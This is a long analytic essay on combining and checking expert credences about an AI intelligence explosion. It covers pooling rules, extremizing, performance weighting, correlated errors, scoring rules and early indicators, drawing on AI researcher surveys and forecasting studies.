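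The institute traced part of the disagreement to general views of how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group often started from the damage that humans have done to less intelligent species. One reader of the results argued that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because unprecedented events have no historical examples. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a warning sign.

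Participants in other adversarial collaborations also find it hard to say whether they have changed their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed reported a change in belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer. Joint studies had at least shown some of them the conditions under which each side's theory holds. But the AI forecasters could not run an experiment on the year 2100, and most of the shorter-range questions they chose will not resolve until 2030.

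## How can many credences be combined into one?

Experts rarely come to agree about where AI is heading by discussing it, so anyone who wants a single probability has to calculate it from their differing credences. Doing this by a stated rule is called pooling, and the result depends on the rule. If three people give an intelligence explosion probabilities of 2%, 40% and 90%, the most common rules produce pooled figures of 44%, 40% or 33%. For the 2023 survey question about the explosion argument, the pooled figure can be anywhere from 21% to 50%, depending on the rule and on what respondents who chose the lowest range meant.

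### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The arithmetic mean of these three credences is

(0.02 + 0.40 + 0.90) ÷ 3 = 0.44, or 44%.

The median is 40%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Convert each credence to odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root for *n* people, and turn the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (0.0204 × 0.667 × 9)^(1/3) ≈ 0.497

pooled credence = 0.497 ÷ 1.497 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

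Averaging the log-odds comes to the same thing. Here they are −3.89, −0.41 and 2.20, with a mean of −0.70, which corresponds to 33%.

Changing one answer at a time shows how differently the rules respond to extreme views.

| Credences | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 40%, 90% | 44% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.02%, 40%, 90% | 43% | 40% | 10% |
| 2%, 40%, 99.9% | 47% | 40% | 70% |
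| 2%, 20%, 90% | 37% | 20% | 26% |

The mean barely changes if one person's credence is 0.02% rather than 2%. That is reasonable if each person relies on a different theory of how AI research works, one of the theories is right, and nobody knows which. The pooled credence is then the sum of a third of each person's figure, so a theory that makes an explosion very unlikely adds almost nothing, whether its figure is 2% or 0.02%.

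The geometric mean of odds suits a different situation, in which everyone is judging the strength of the same kind of evidence and may err in either direction on the log-odds scale. Someone who says 0.02% is claiming to have far stronger evidence than someone who says 2%, and the pooled result fully reflects that claim. This is an advantage if people choose small numbers carefully, but a serious fault otherwise. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled credence zero, so whoever does the pooling has to replace zeros with some small number, and the result depends on which one they choose.

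The median protects against careless or mistaken answers because it ignores how extreme they are. But it can jump when answers cluster on round numbers. The median answer to AI Impacts' question about human extinction doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to Portfolio, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. About half the respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, so a small change in the group could move the median between the popular answers of 5% and 10%.

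The methods also differ in whether it matters if people pool their credences before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the three people in the example all make an observation that is three times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. Tripling their odds takes their credences to about 6%, 67% and 96%. The geometric mean of their odds also triples, so the pooled credence becomes 60%, the same as if they had pooled first and updated afterwards. The order doesn't affect the median either. But the mean of the new credences is 56%, whereas updating the old mean of 44% gives 70%.

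The mean gives two answers because the observation is also evidence about whom to trust. The person at 90% expected the observation more strongly than the person at 2%, and so deserves more weight once it has happened. With the weights corrected, the mean of the new credences is also 70%. Someone who averages credences year after year with equal weights therefore ignores evidence about who has been right.

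To combine forecasts of dates, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability, then takes the mean of all the curves for each year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Averaging can let a confident minority determine the early part of the pooled curve. If one researcher in ten were certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive next year and the rest were certain that it would take a century, the pooled forecast would give it a 10% chance of arriving next year, even though nobody in the group believes that figure.

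### Extremizing

Pooling usually produces a moderate figure, which can be too moderate. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different clue that is three times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. Each moves to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Every pooling rule described so far gives 75% for the pair. But someone who had both clues would multiply the odds by three twice, reaching 9 to 1, or 90%.

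Extremizing corrects for this by multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1. In the example of the two clues, a factor of 2 turns 75% into 90%. If both forecasters had found the *same* clue, the right factor would be 1, because the second forecaster would add nothing. Partly overlapping evidence calls for something in between. For the credences of 2%, 40% and 90%, a factor of 1.5 gives

−0.70 × 1.5 = −1.05,

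which turns 33% into 26%.

In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested the method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The forecasts came from the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. They modelled each person's log-odds as a shrunken, noisy version of the right answer, estimated the shrinkage, and reversed it by extremizing the geometric mean of the odds. Their formula beat several widely used rules, including simple averaging.

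In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two reasons why moderate pooled figures are so common. First, a person who ought to say 95% can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by far more, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the mean of the log-odds. Second, people give less extreme probabilities because they know that others have information they lack. This affects all three rules.

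Extremizing therefore helps a group less when its members have already shared more of their information. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the team behind these studies, and Dan Gardner report that extremizing brought large gains for ordinary teams but did little for teams of superforecasters, who were better at sharing information.

AI researchers read the same papers and follow the same benchmark results, and people on both sides of the argument about returns to research rely on the same few historical estimates. If two researchers read the same estimate and both settle on 30%, extremizing their answers counts that estimate twice.

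But some important evidence is private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up there. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish called that evidence proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. People inside Anthropic can therefore judge the estimate using evidence that outsiders can't see.

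This is a reason to extremize a pool that includes both insiders and outsiders, but a poor reason to extremize the surveys. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the 2024 survey thought it probably underrepresented staff at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. If few insiders took part, extremizing can't recover what they know. Extremizing also lowers any pooled credence that is already below 50%, so if the insiders' evidence favours a large speed-up, it could move the result further from the truth.

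There is a more basic problem with treating 50% as the neutral point. In the example of the two clues, both forecasters started there. Suppose instead that everyone would give an explosion 10% before looking at any specific evidence about AI research. A pooled credence of 33% then shows that the evidence has, on balance, pushed people *up*, and extremizing should push the figure up further. The calculation adds 1.5 times the movement in log-odds to the starting point:

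−2.20 + 1.5 × (−0.70 + 2.20) ≈ 0.05, or 51%.

The same credences and the same factor give a combined credence of 26% or 51%, depending on what credence the experts are assumed to have started with. Experts disagree about the right starting credence for an intelligence explosion at least as much as they disagree about the evidence.

The size of the factor is also a guess. Satopää and colleagues could estimate it because their questions had known answers, but an intelligence explosion has never happened, so there are no outcomes to fit the factor to. If experts are overconfident about the distant future, the best factor would be below 1. The case for extremizing today's credences in an intelligence explosion is therefore weak.

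### Weighting people by their record

All the rules so far treat all experts equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Researchers and public agencies have used it for subjects where direct data are scarce, such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents.

Each expert answers a set of questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50%, and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the highest value.

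The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1, while an overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, scores only about 0.006 with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4. The model multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high, the calibrated expert would get more than 80 times as much weight. Experts below a certain calibration score get no weight at all, so one or two people often determine the result.

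The final forecast is a weighted mean. Suppose that the people with credences of 2%, 40% and 90% earn weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The pooled credence is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

If the first and last people swap weights, the combined credence is 71%. So knowing whom to trust would matter far more than choosing between the mean and the median.

The model has a better validation record than most pooling methods. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance-based weights beat equal weights in all but one, but this comparison used the same test questions to set and judge the weights. For a fairer check, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged them on the rest. Performance-based weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies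 on a combined measure of calibration and information. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

On the held-back questions, equal weights were better calibrated, but performance weights won on the combined measure because their ranges were much narrower. An earlier check of 14 studies by Clemen (2008) found a weaker advantage, with performance weights winning in nine. That result could easily be due to chance, although Cooke disputed Clemen's method of holding back one question at a time. The evidence supports using performance weights when there are enough good test questions, but it doesn't show that they always help.

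Good test questions are hard to find for an intelligence explosion. The fixed-probabilities questions that Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents come close to the format the classical model requires, but each person answered for only four tasks, far too few to separate skill from luck. A researcher who correctly predicts when AI will fold laundry also may not be good at judging whether automated research would meet diminishing returns. Test questions about research itself would be more relevant, such as how much a new model shortens a typical experiment, or whether a result from a small training run holds up in a large one.

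### The surprisingly popular answer

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes another method, which finds well-informed people without needing a record of their past forecasts. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Their best-known example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also predict many yes answers because they know the mistake is common. So "no" gets more votes than the group predicts, and the method selects it even though it is the minority answer. Prelec and colleagues found that the method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority vote on questions with known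 answers, including state capitals and dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions.

Using the method here would require a survey question with definite answers, such as whether technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI taking over nearly all research and development. Each respondent would answer yes or no and estimate the percentage of other respondents who would say yes. If 30% said yes but respondents had predicted 20% on average, "yes" would be surprisingly popular.

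No survey has collected both kinds of answer about the intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher, but only about when HLMI would arrive, and the answers don't show whether respondents thought others expected it earlier or later. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks its members to predict one another's votes, but only votes they will cast in 2030.

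Even a suitable survey might mislead. The method works when an informed minority knows both the truth and the common mistake. Nobody knows whether an explosion will happen, although some people may have better evidence than others. An answer can also be surprisingly popular for social reasons. If many researchers privately expect an explosion but keep quiet for fear of looking like crackpots, everyone will underestimate their number, and "yes" will be surprisingly popular even if the people who chose it have no special knowledge.

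### How many independent opinions are there?

Averaging many answers works because individual errors cancel out. Here, a person's error is the gap between their credence and the one they would reach by judging all the available evidence well. If errors were unrelated, the typical error of the mean would shrink with the square root of the number of people, so the mean of a thousand researchers' credences would typically have about 1/32 the error of one researcher's credence.

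Errors that people share do not cancel. Suppose that every pair of errors has an average correlation *c*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The mean of *n* answers is then only as accurate as the mean of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent answers. For a thousand people and a correlation of 0.3, this is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3.

A thousand respondents would count as about three independent opinions. Inviting more would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/*c*, however large *n* becomes.

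| Average error correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for a single event that has not yet happened, because a mistake that everyone makes cannot be detected from the answers alone. Researchers' estimates might differ widely and still all be too high or too low.

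Recent updates show how forecasters could come to share an error. After METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, many people reconsidered when powerful AI would arrive. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, among others. If ten people raise their credences after reading the same report, they have one new piece of evidence between them. If the report is wrong, all ten have moved in the wrong direction, and most of them can't check it because Anthropic withheld the key data.

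Some of them may also have been reacting late to older evidence. thezvi thinks that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about the speed of their work. But those statements are widely known too. Social ties add to the problem. Mother Jones describes the circle of organizations most worried about extreme risks as a small world. Sceptics can also share mistakes, for example by all relying on a past failure of AI that is now weak evidence.

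The formula also explains why a narrow margin of error around a survey result can be misleading. Grace and colleagues warn that the band around their pooled 2023 forecast for HLMI is narrower than the 2022 band because they surveyed more people, not because respondents' predictions converged. A narrow band means that they measured the average opinion of AI researchers precisely, but that opinion could still be far from the truth.

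The 299 answers about the explosion argument from 2023 have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the standard error of their mean is 25 ÷ √299, or about 1.5 points. Suppose that the answers differ only because people make errors, and that those errors have a correlation of 0.3. The variance among the answers is then only 70% of the total error variance, because shared errors don't create disagreement. Each person's typical error is 25 ÷ √0.7, or about 30 points. With that correlation, 299 answers are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, so the typical error of the mean is 30 ÷ √3.3, or about 17 points, which is more than ten times the standard error. On those assumptions, a pooled credence of 44% is compatible with a well-informed credence of 27% or 61%.

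Grace and colleagues are cautious. They note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields, but that AI researchers have no known special skill in forecasting, and that answers that differ so much can't all be close to the truth.

One way to get more independent opinions is to survey people who rely on different evidence. Ten people from economics, chip design, laboratory management and the history of technology might be more informative than a thousand authors from the same conferences. Another option is to pool within each group before pooling across groups, so that the largest group doesn't dominate, though this only helps if the groups make different mistakes. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median for superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 75% for all respondents together, but the average of the four group medians was 64%.

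### A pooled figure for the surveys

The 2023 survey has the latest available distribution of answers about whether the explosion argument is broadly correct. The shares of respondents who chose each of the five probability ranges, from lowest to highest, were 23%, 24%, 24%, 20% and 9%. To pool the answers, we have to replace each range with a single number. The simplest choice is the midpoint, which to the nearest ten is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

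The lowest range needs special care because it covers everything from 0 to 20%. Changing the credence assumed for everyone in it from 10% to 1% tests how much the choice of value matters. Both values are consistent with the published answers.

| Pooling rule | Lowest range counted as 10% | Lowest range counted as 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44% | 42% |
| Median | 50% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 42% | 29% |
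| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 37% | 21% |

The mean moves by two percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by 13. The median doesn't move, but it is 50% in the table only because each answer is treated as the midpoint of its range. If answers were spread evenly within each range, the median would be about 43%.

If we place each answer at the midpoint of its range, the mean and the geometric mean of odds nearly agree. They differ much only if many researchers in the lowest range dismiss the argument almost entirely. That is possible, since a quarter of the researchers in 2016 gave a chance of 1% or less that machines would become vastly better than people within two years of HLMI. But it is unlikely that everyone in the lowest range meant 1%. If half of them meant 1% and the other half 10%, the geometric mean of odds would be 35%. If they all meant 0.1%, it would be 19%.

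Changing the value assigned to the highest range has a smaller effect because fewer people chose that range. Counting their answers as 99% instead of 90%, with the lowest range back at 10%, raises the geometric mean of odds from 42% to 47%. With the lowest range at 1% and the highest at 99%, the result is 34%.

The mean of 44% is the most defensible single figure for this question. The geometric mean of odds requires detail about extreme answers that the ranges don't contain, while the mean hardly depends on that detail. But a reasonable alternative gives 29%, and neither calculation allows for shared errors.

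The earlier surveys give almost the same result. With each range set to its midpoint, the geometric mean of odds corresponds to a credence of 41% in 2016 and 43% in 2022, so the pooled credence has been about as stable as the individual ranges.

The choice of question matters more than the choice between the mean and the median. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 results, the quartiles for explosive technological improvement within two years of HLMI were 5%, 20% and 50%. Treated as three survey answers, these values have a mean of 25%, a median of 20% and a geometric mean of odds of 19%, all far below 44%. The difference comes from the wording and the shorter period, so no pooling rule can remove it.

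The 44% figure is a conditional credence, because the argument assumes that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Allowing for that condition means multiplying each person's credence in such automation by their credence in the argument before pooling the results. Suppose one researcher gives automation 90% and the argument 80%, and another gives them 20% and 10%. Their products are 72% and 2%, with a mean of 37%. Multiplying the group's two means, 55% and 45%, gives only 25%, because it ignores that the same person is optimistic about both.

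### When to report the spread

A single pooled credence is useful when someone has to make a decision and every reasonable pooling rule leads to the same choice. Suppose a government can take a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent if an explosion occurred. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of an explosion is above 10%. Every pooled figure in the table of survey results is higher than that, so a government that was sure AI would take over research would not need to argue about pooling rules.

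If the precaution costs 35% of the damage, it is worth taking under the mean, but under the geometric mean of odds it is worth taking only if we count the lowest range as 10%. Reporting only "44%" would then make the decision look easy, when it depends on what a quarter of the respondents meant by "quite unlikely". The government needs to see the whole distribution in that case.

The spread also shows whether learning more before acting is worthwhile. Suppose an unprepared society would lose 100 units in an intelligence explosion, and preparing uses 30 units but prevents the whole loss. If every expert's credence is 44%, the expected loss without preparing is 44 units, so society should prepare. Suppose instead that half the experts say 80% and half say 8%, because they disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop the feedback loop. The mean is still 44%, and preparing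 still looks better than doing nothing.

But suppose that an experiment could show which half of the experts is right, and that each half is equally likely to be. If the result supported the experts at 80%, society would prepare, at a cost of 30 units. If it supported those at 8%, society would not prepare and would face an expected loss of 8 units. The average cost would be 19 units instead of 30, so the experiment would be worth up to 11 units if its result came in time. The pooled figure is 44% in both cases, so it can't show that the experiment is worth paying for.

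Reporting the share of answers in each range takes only one more line than reporting the mean. Anyone who quotes a single figure should also state the question asked and the rule used to combine the answers, because another reasonable question or rule could have produced half that number.

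## Can a forecast of a one-time event be checked before it resolves?

Nobody can fully check a forecast of an intelligence explosion in advance, and even the outcome will be weak evidence about whether a credence of 40% was a good one. People can partly check the forecast by looking at the forecaster's record on other questions, comparing her answers with those of other skilled forecasters, watching for early signs that believers and sceptics disagree about whether we will see, or asking how often similar things have happened before.

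### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. Of every 100 days to which she gives a 40% chance of rain, about 40 should be wet. The Brier score also reflects how well she tells likely events from unlikely ones. For one forecast it is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the probability she gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

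If she gives 40% to each of ten events and four of them happen, her calibration is perfect, but her average score is

(4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.24,

barely better than saying 50% every time. A colleague who gives 80% to the four events that happen and 10% to the six that don't scores 0.022. His calibration is a little off, since everything he called 80% likely happened, but his forecasts are far more useful.

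An intelligence explosion gives each forecaster only one score.

| Credence | Score if the explosion happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Whatever happens, a forecast of 40% will score worse than some more extreme forecast, even if 40% was the best possible reading of the evidence. Its advantage would show only over many events. Among 25 comparable events, about ten should happen if 40% is the right figure and about five if 20% is, and chance typically shifts either count by about two. A single intelligence explosion would favour 40% over 20% by only two to one, and if none occurred, that would favour 20% by four to three.

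Extreme credences are easier to test. If an explosion happens, that outcome will favour someone who said 40% over someone who said 0.1% by 400 to one. The Brier score would barely separate credences of 1% and 0.1% in that case, scoring them 0.98 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would separate them more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends the logarithmic score for cataclysms, where the worst mistake is to treat a real danger as negligible.

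None of this works for a forecast without a deadline. Someone who says an explosion will come "eventually" can always wait longer, so no outcome can count against her.

### Does short-range skill carry over?

One event isn't enough to judge a forecaster's skill, so people usually look at the forecaster's record on other questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as consistently strong performance relative to others, measured across many questions so that luck matters less. Superforecasters have shown this kind of skill, but mostly on short-range questions. The tournament that identified them asked about events a few weeks to several months ahead, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

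The questions also covered only events that their writers thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening, as Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert*. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But Tetlock and his co-authors concede that nobody had tested whether the same methods help with rare, extreme events, and they see statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

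The superforecasters in METR's pilot gave a threefold speed-up an 8% chance, just outside the range of probabilities on which the tournament tested superforecasters. They gave extreme events in society less than 0.5%, far outside that range. Superforecasters' record is good evidence that they can tell a 30% chance from a 60% chance for events in the next few months, but much weaker evidence that the chance of a speed-up is 8% rather than 2% or 20%.

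Some of the skill probably carries over to long-range questions. Starting from how often similar things have happened, and noticing when a question is ambiguous, should help at any range. Tetlock and colleagues argue that giving a good record no weight would mean being certain that nothing carries over, which is a strong claim. Doubt about superforecasters is also no reason to trust an AI researcher with no forecasting record more than them, because nobody has tested her at either range.

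### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

The best-known evidence on expert forecasting comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which examined political and economic forecasts, mostly over one to five years. Specialists struggled to outdo well-informed people from other fields or simple extrapolation from past rates of change. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at the scores and found that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed from hearing the book cited as proof that expert forecasts become worthless after five years. When Tetlock wrote the book, very few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

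Those longer forecasts could be checked in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues reported the results in a 2023 paper. In 1988 and 1997, they had asked 47 people how likely various countries were to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. The 34 people in the 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did much better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On average, they gave North Korea a 72% chance and Pakistan a 71% chance of building nuclear weapons over 25 years, while the others gave both about 50%. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes (0.097 against 0.092). Replying to commentators in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) accept the suggestion that "causal regularity" explains the difference.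 Countries build nuclear weapons through well-understood steps, while borders change for many different local reasons. Expertise helps most when a process is regular enough to learn but its pattern isn't obvious to everyone.

The proliferation result shows that useful forecasts over 25 years are possible, but the result is narrow. Only 15 of the 47 people counted as proliferation specialists, and just three countries changed their nuclear status. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the form had no option between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and his co-authors also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

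Tetlock and colleagues had expected proliferation specialists to raise false alarms, because alarm makes their work seem more important. Everyone overestimated the risk of proliferation, but the specialists did so less than the others. This only mildly eases the suspicion that AI researchers exaggerate the importance of their own field, because AI companies have far more money at stake than those specialists did.

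Another finding shows how a good record can depend on one event. On average, the specialists gave nuclear war within 25 years an 11% chance, and the others gave it 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse than the others. Nobody knows how close the world came. A decade without an intelligence explosion would improve sceptics' scores in the same way, whether the risk had been negligible or merely hadn't materialized.

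Muehlhauser hoped to learn from the track record of older long-range forecasts but mostly could not. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast expected automation to have advanced by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear what would count. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. Someone whose predictions come true half the time did well if she gave them a 50% chance, but badly if she gave them 90%. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the forecasts.

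*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would match human thinking, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from writings going back to the 1950s. Predictors most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were writing in. The study is also widely known for concluding that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) found that this conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert, so Good appeared on both sides of the comparison.

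Armstrong's corrected figures show differences between groups. 54% of the predictions by researchers in artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. These percentages are rough because each group had so few predictions, and they can't show which group was more accurate.

The cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years remains after the correction, which suggests that many predictors were not responding to evidence about AI. This isn't proof, because someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always put the even-odds date 20 years away, without contradicting herself. But she should also say that she has no idea which year it will be, and few of the famous predictions came with such a warning. Not every group of experts expected AI soon, either.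 MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from AI, points to a survey that the researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, in which experts' most common answer for adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years.

### When is an expert's intuition trustworthy?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The expert's subject must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with prompt feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, because the same kinds of position recur and a bad move soon loses a piece. Someone who picks individual shares may feel confident but meets neither condition very well.

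AI researchers meet the conditions for much of their daily work. Someone who has run hundreds of experiments and seen within days which ones failed may correctly predict the next result without being able to say why. Staff at frontier companies also get fairly quick feedback on which tasks they can hand over to AI systems, so their intuitions about how much research AI could take over next year deserve some trust.

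Researchers have not been able to test their predictions about whether the feedback loop would sustain itself and learn from their mistakes, because none of them has seen AI take over research completely. They have learned from years in laboratories how research responds to somewhat more staff and much more computing power, but not how it would respond to a thousandfold increase in staff with the same chips. A strong feeling that progress will explode or fizzle out is therefore not expert intuition in Kahneman and Klein's sense, and an expert's reasons should count for more than her confidence.

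### Scoring forecasters against one another

When the outcome is unknown, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict one another. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same.

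They tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that prizes would go to random participants.

The two competing groups were almost equally accurate, and both clearly beat the control group. People who tried to match the panel did slightly worse when the score covered their whole range of uncertainty, not just their central estimate. The experiment shows that the method can make people take a question as seriously as a real accuracy prize does. But skilled forecasters are unlikely to share a large mistake about next month's weather, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method gives accurate answers when they do share one.

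That weakness matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Suppose a forecaster's own credence is 40%, but she expects the other group's median to be 8%. If her penalty is the square of the distance from that median, she expects a penalty of 0.32², or about 0.10, for answering honestly and none for answering 8%. She therefore has an incentive to report what she thinks is the conventional view. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that this adjustment makes sense only if she expects the others to be biased, and that people with strong records usually aren't. But those records come from short-range questions, so the reply depends on the same untested assumption that skill carries over to longer-range ones.

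Private evidence causes a similar problem, since a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other group doesn't know. The proposed solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help with an obscure article in a foreign language, but not with evidence that a company keeps secret, such as the data Anthropic removed from METR's report, because everyone outside the company will miss it together.

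Although reciprocal scoring is therefore a good way to get careful answers from a panel, it does little to show whether a dissenter is right. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, but acknowledge that the overall gains may be modest and extend only one to five years ahead.

### Early indicators

An early indicator is something that people can observe fairly soon and that is more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. Take a researcher with a credence of 40%. She thinks that by 2028 there is a 60% chance of a particular observation, say AI systems completing month-long research projects unaided, if an explosion is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The observation would triple her odds:

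(0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (0.60 ÷ 0.20) = 2, or 67%.

If 2028 passes without it, her odds should halve, because the absence has a 40% chance if an explosion is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. Her credence would then fall to 25%. Before 2028 she should expect the observation with a probability of

0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.36, or 36%.

Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible results average to her present credence (0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25% ≈ 40%). If they didn't, she would expect her credence to rise or fall on average, and she should already have adjusted it.

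Indicators are more useful for updating a credence than for showing whose credence was right. A sceptic at 10% who agrees about the 60% and the 20% would give the observation a 24% probability. The first researcher would give it 36%, so seeing it would favour her over him by only 1.5 to one. Even a perfect set of indicators couldn't favour her by more than four to one, the ratio of their credences, because at best it would reveal the outcome.

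An indicator tests the two sides much better if they disagree about how likely it is. If believers give it 70% and sceptics 10%, its occurrence favours the believers by seven to one. Tetlock and colleagues propose that opposing camps agree on such questions in advance and state how far each possible result would move them, so that neither can explain away an unfavourable result.

Good indicators are hard to find, as the adversarial collaboration on AI risk showed when its best cruxes promised to close so little of the gap. METR's pilot illustrates one reason. The superforecasters' move from 8% to 18% on the assumption about month-long projects amounts to multiplying their odds by 2.5. For the specialists, the factor was only 1.03. The same observation would therefore be real news to one group and almost none to the other. (These factors come from group medians, so they needn't describe any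 one forecaster.)

High scores on RE-Bench would arrive sooner, but participants said they would learn little from them. One already expected superhuman coding, and another thought developers would train their systems to the test without giving them broader skills. A panel's agreement that AI could replace human researchers would be stronger evidence, but it might come only just before an explosion or after it had begun.

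### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. It gives forecasters a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's theory of AI research, and they need strong evidence to move far from it. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar.

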